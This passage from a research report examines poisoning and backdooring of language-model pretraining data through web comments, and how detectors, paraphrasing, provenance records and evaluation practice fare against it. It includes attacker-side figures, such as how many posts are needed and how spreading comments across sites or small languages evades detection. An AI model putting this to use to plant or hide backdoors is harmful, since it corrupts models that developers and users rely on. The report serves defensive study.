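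At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to place 250 poisoned documents. An attacker who targeted only pages with comments would need about 6,300 successful posts. The filters offered little protection specifically against poisoned comments, since 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments passed them and 7.2% of pages with the original comments did.

These comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 3% of a 1,700-token document, so a classifier that scores the whole page might miss them. Scoring 300-token passages would make the poison more prominent but would split the corpus into about 870 million passages, and a 0.61% false positive rate would then produce 5.3 million false alarms. An attacker might also need more than 250 such comments to plant a backdoor, because Souly and colleagues used at least 400 random tokens in each poisoned document.

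Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which removes certain kinds of poison without detecting them. When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased poisoned pages, random characters placed after a trigger survived in 1.2% of documents. Harmful answers survived in 70%, but the trigger for them survived in only 6.7%. Claims that one company or product is better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting 260 billion tokens would cost about $156,000 at GPT-6 Luna's price, less than having GPT-6 Sol read them. Rewriting therefore looks promising against backdoors with artificial triggers but much weaker against ordinary-looking propaganda.

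### What provenance records would add

A *provenance record* shows where a piece of training text came from, and ideally who wrote it and when. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* proposes separating comments from the main text, giving less weight to pages that anyone can edit, and comparing successive crawls to find newly added text. The researchers did not test these proposals.

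Such records could greatly shorten the list of suspect documents. If an auditor had reason to believe the poison came from comments, and 3.4% of the corpus had comments, screening only those pages would reduce the 945,500 false alarms to about 32,000. The auditor would miss any poison that arrived another way.

Records could also improve pooled tests by helping auditors put an attacker's documents in the same pool. Grouping by website would not help against someone who posted one comment on each of 250 sites. Grouping by software would hardly help either, since 85% of the pages with comments use WordPress. Grouping by date might work better, because an automated campaign could add all its comments between two crawls, and an auditor could then pool all the text added in that period. Grouping by account name would be better still, but about 23% of the pages with comments accept posts without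 an account.

### Rare but legitimate data

A detector that looks for unusual examples can mistake rare clean data for poison. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Like Oil and Water* with EPIC, a defence that repeatedly removes training examples whose effects on the model differ from those of other examples. In SAGE's comparison, EPIC removed about 40,000 images to catch 87 poisoned ones.

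One dataset contained bird photos, with water birds on land as the rarest group, and the other contained face photos, with blond men as the rarest group. EPIC removed nearly all the poison, but it removed the rarest clean images at about the same rate. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared EPIC with a version that could not remove clean images of rare groups, and found that ordinary EPIC lowered accuracy on the worst-served group by 3.2 to 14.3 percentage points. In the experiment with the largest drop, that accuracy fell from 54.8% to 40.5% while overall accuracy stayed at about 94%, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the drop.

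A training method meant to help rare groups can also strengthen a poisoning attack. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that a first model gets wrong. On the face dataset, these included nearly all the poisoned images. The attack success rate was 97.7%, compared with 0.3% when the researchers prevented the method from giving those images extra weight.

The 945,500 false alarms in a web corpus might be concentrated in particular kinds of text. A language that makes up 0.1% of the corpus has only 155,000 documents, so deleting the shortlist could in principle remove all of them while shrinking the corpus by less than 1%. Small languages may also be attractive targets, because an attacker needs fewer documents to make up a large share of the text in that language.

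Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suspect that ASSET and Confusion Training have the same weakness, because a small trusted set is unlikely to include enough examples from rare groups. They did not test those detectors or Telltale. Telltale's mistakes give some reason for concern, since in two experiments the trained model had misclassified about 59% of the clean images that Telltale flagged. Before deleting a shortlist, a developer should check how much it would remove from each language and subject.

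### How researchers test defences

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. The most common poison rates were 1% and 5%. 1% is about 6,200 times the rate of 250 documents in 155 million, and even the Narcissus experiment's 0.05% is about 310 times that rate.

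Most of the papers don't discuss what the defence does when there is no attack, so readers can't estimate false alarms on clean data. They also rarely report running time, which makes it hard to tell whether a method could handle a web corpus. About 58% consider an attacker who adapts to the defence. Many rely on two attacks from 2017 that use false labels and simple triggers.

Abad and colleagues also tested a selection of defences themselves and found that good results on simple datasets often did not carry over to harder ones. Gao and colleagues avoided several of the common weaknesses by testing Telltale on clean data, on text and against a disguised attack, but they did not test it on anything close to the size of a web corpus. A first test at that scale could be cheap for some detectors. Running a small classifier on two million ordinary web documents of 1,700 tokens each would cost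 about $34, and that is enough documents to check for a false positive rate of 1.5 in a million.
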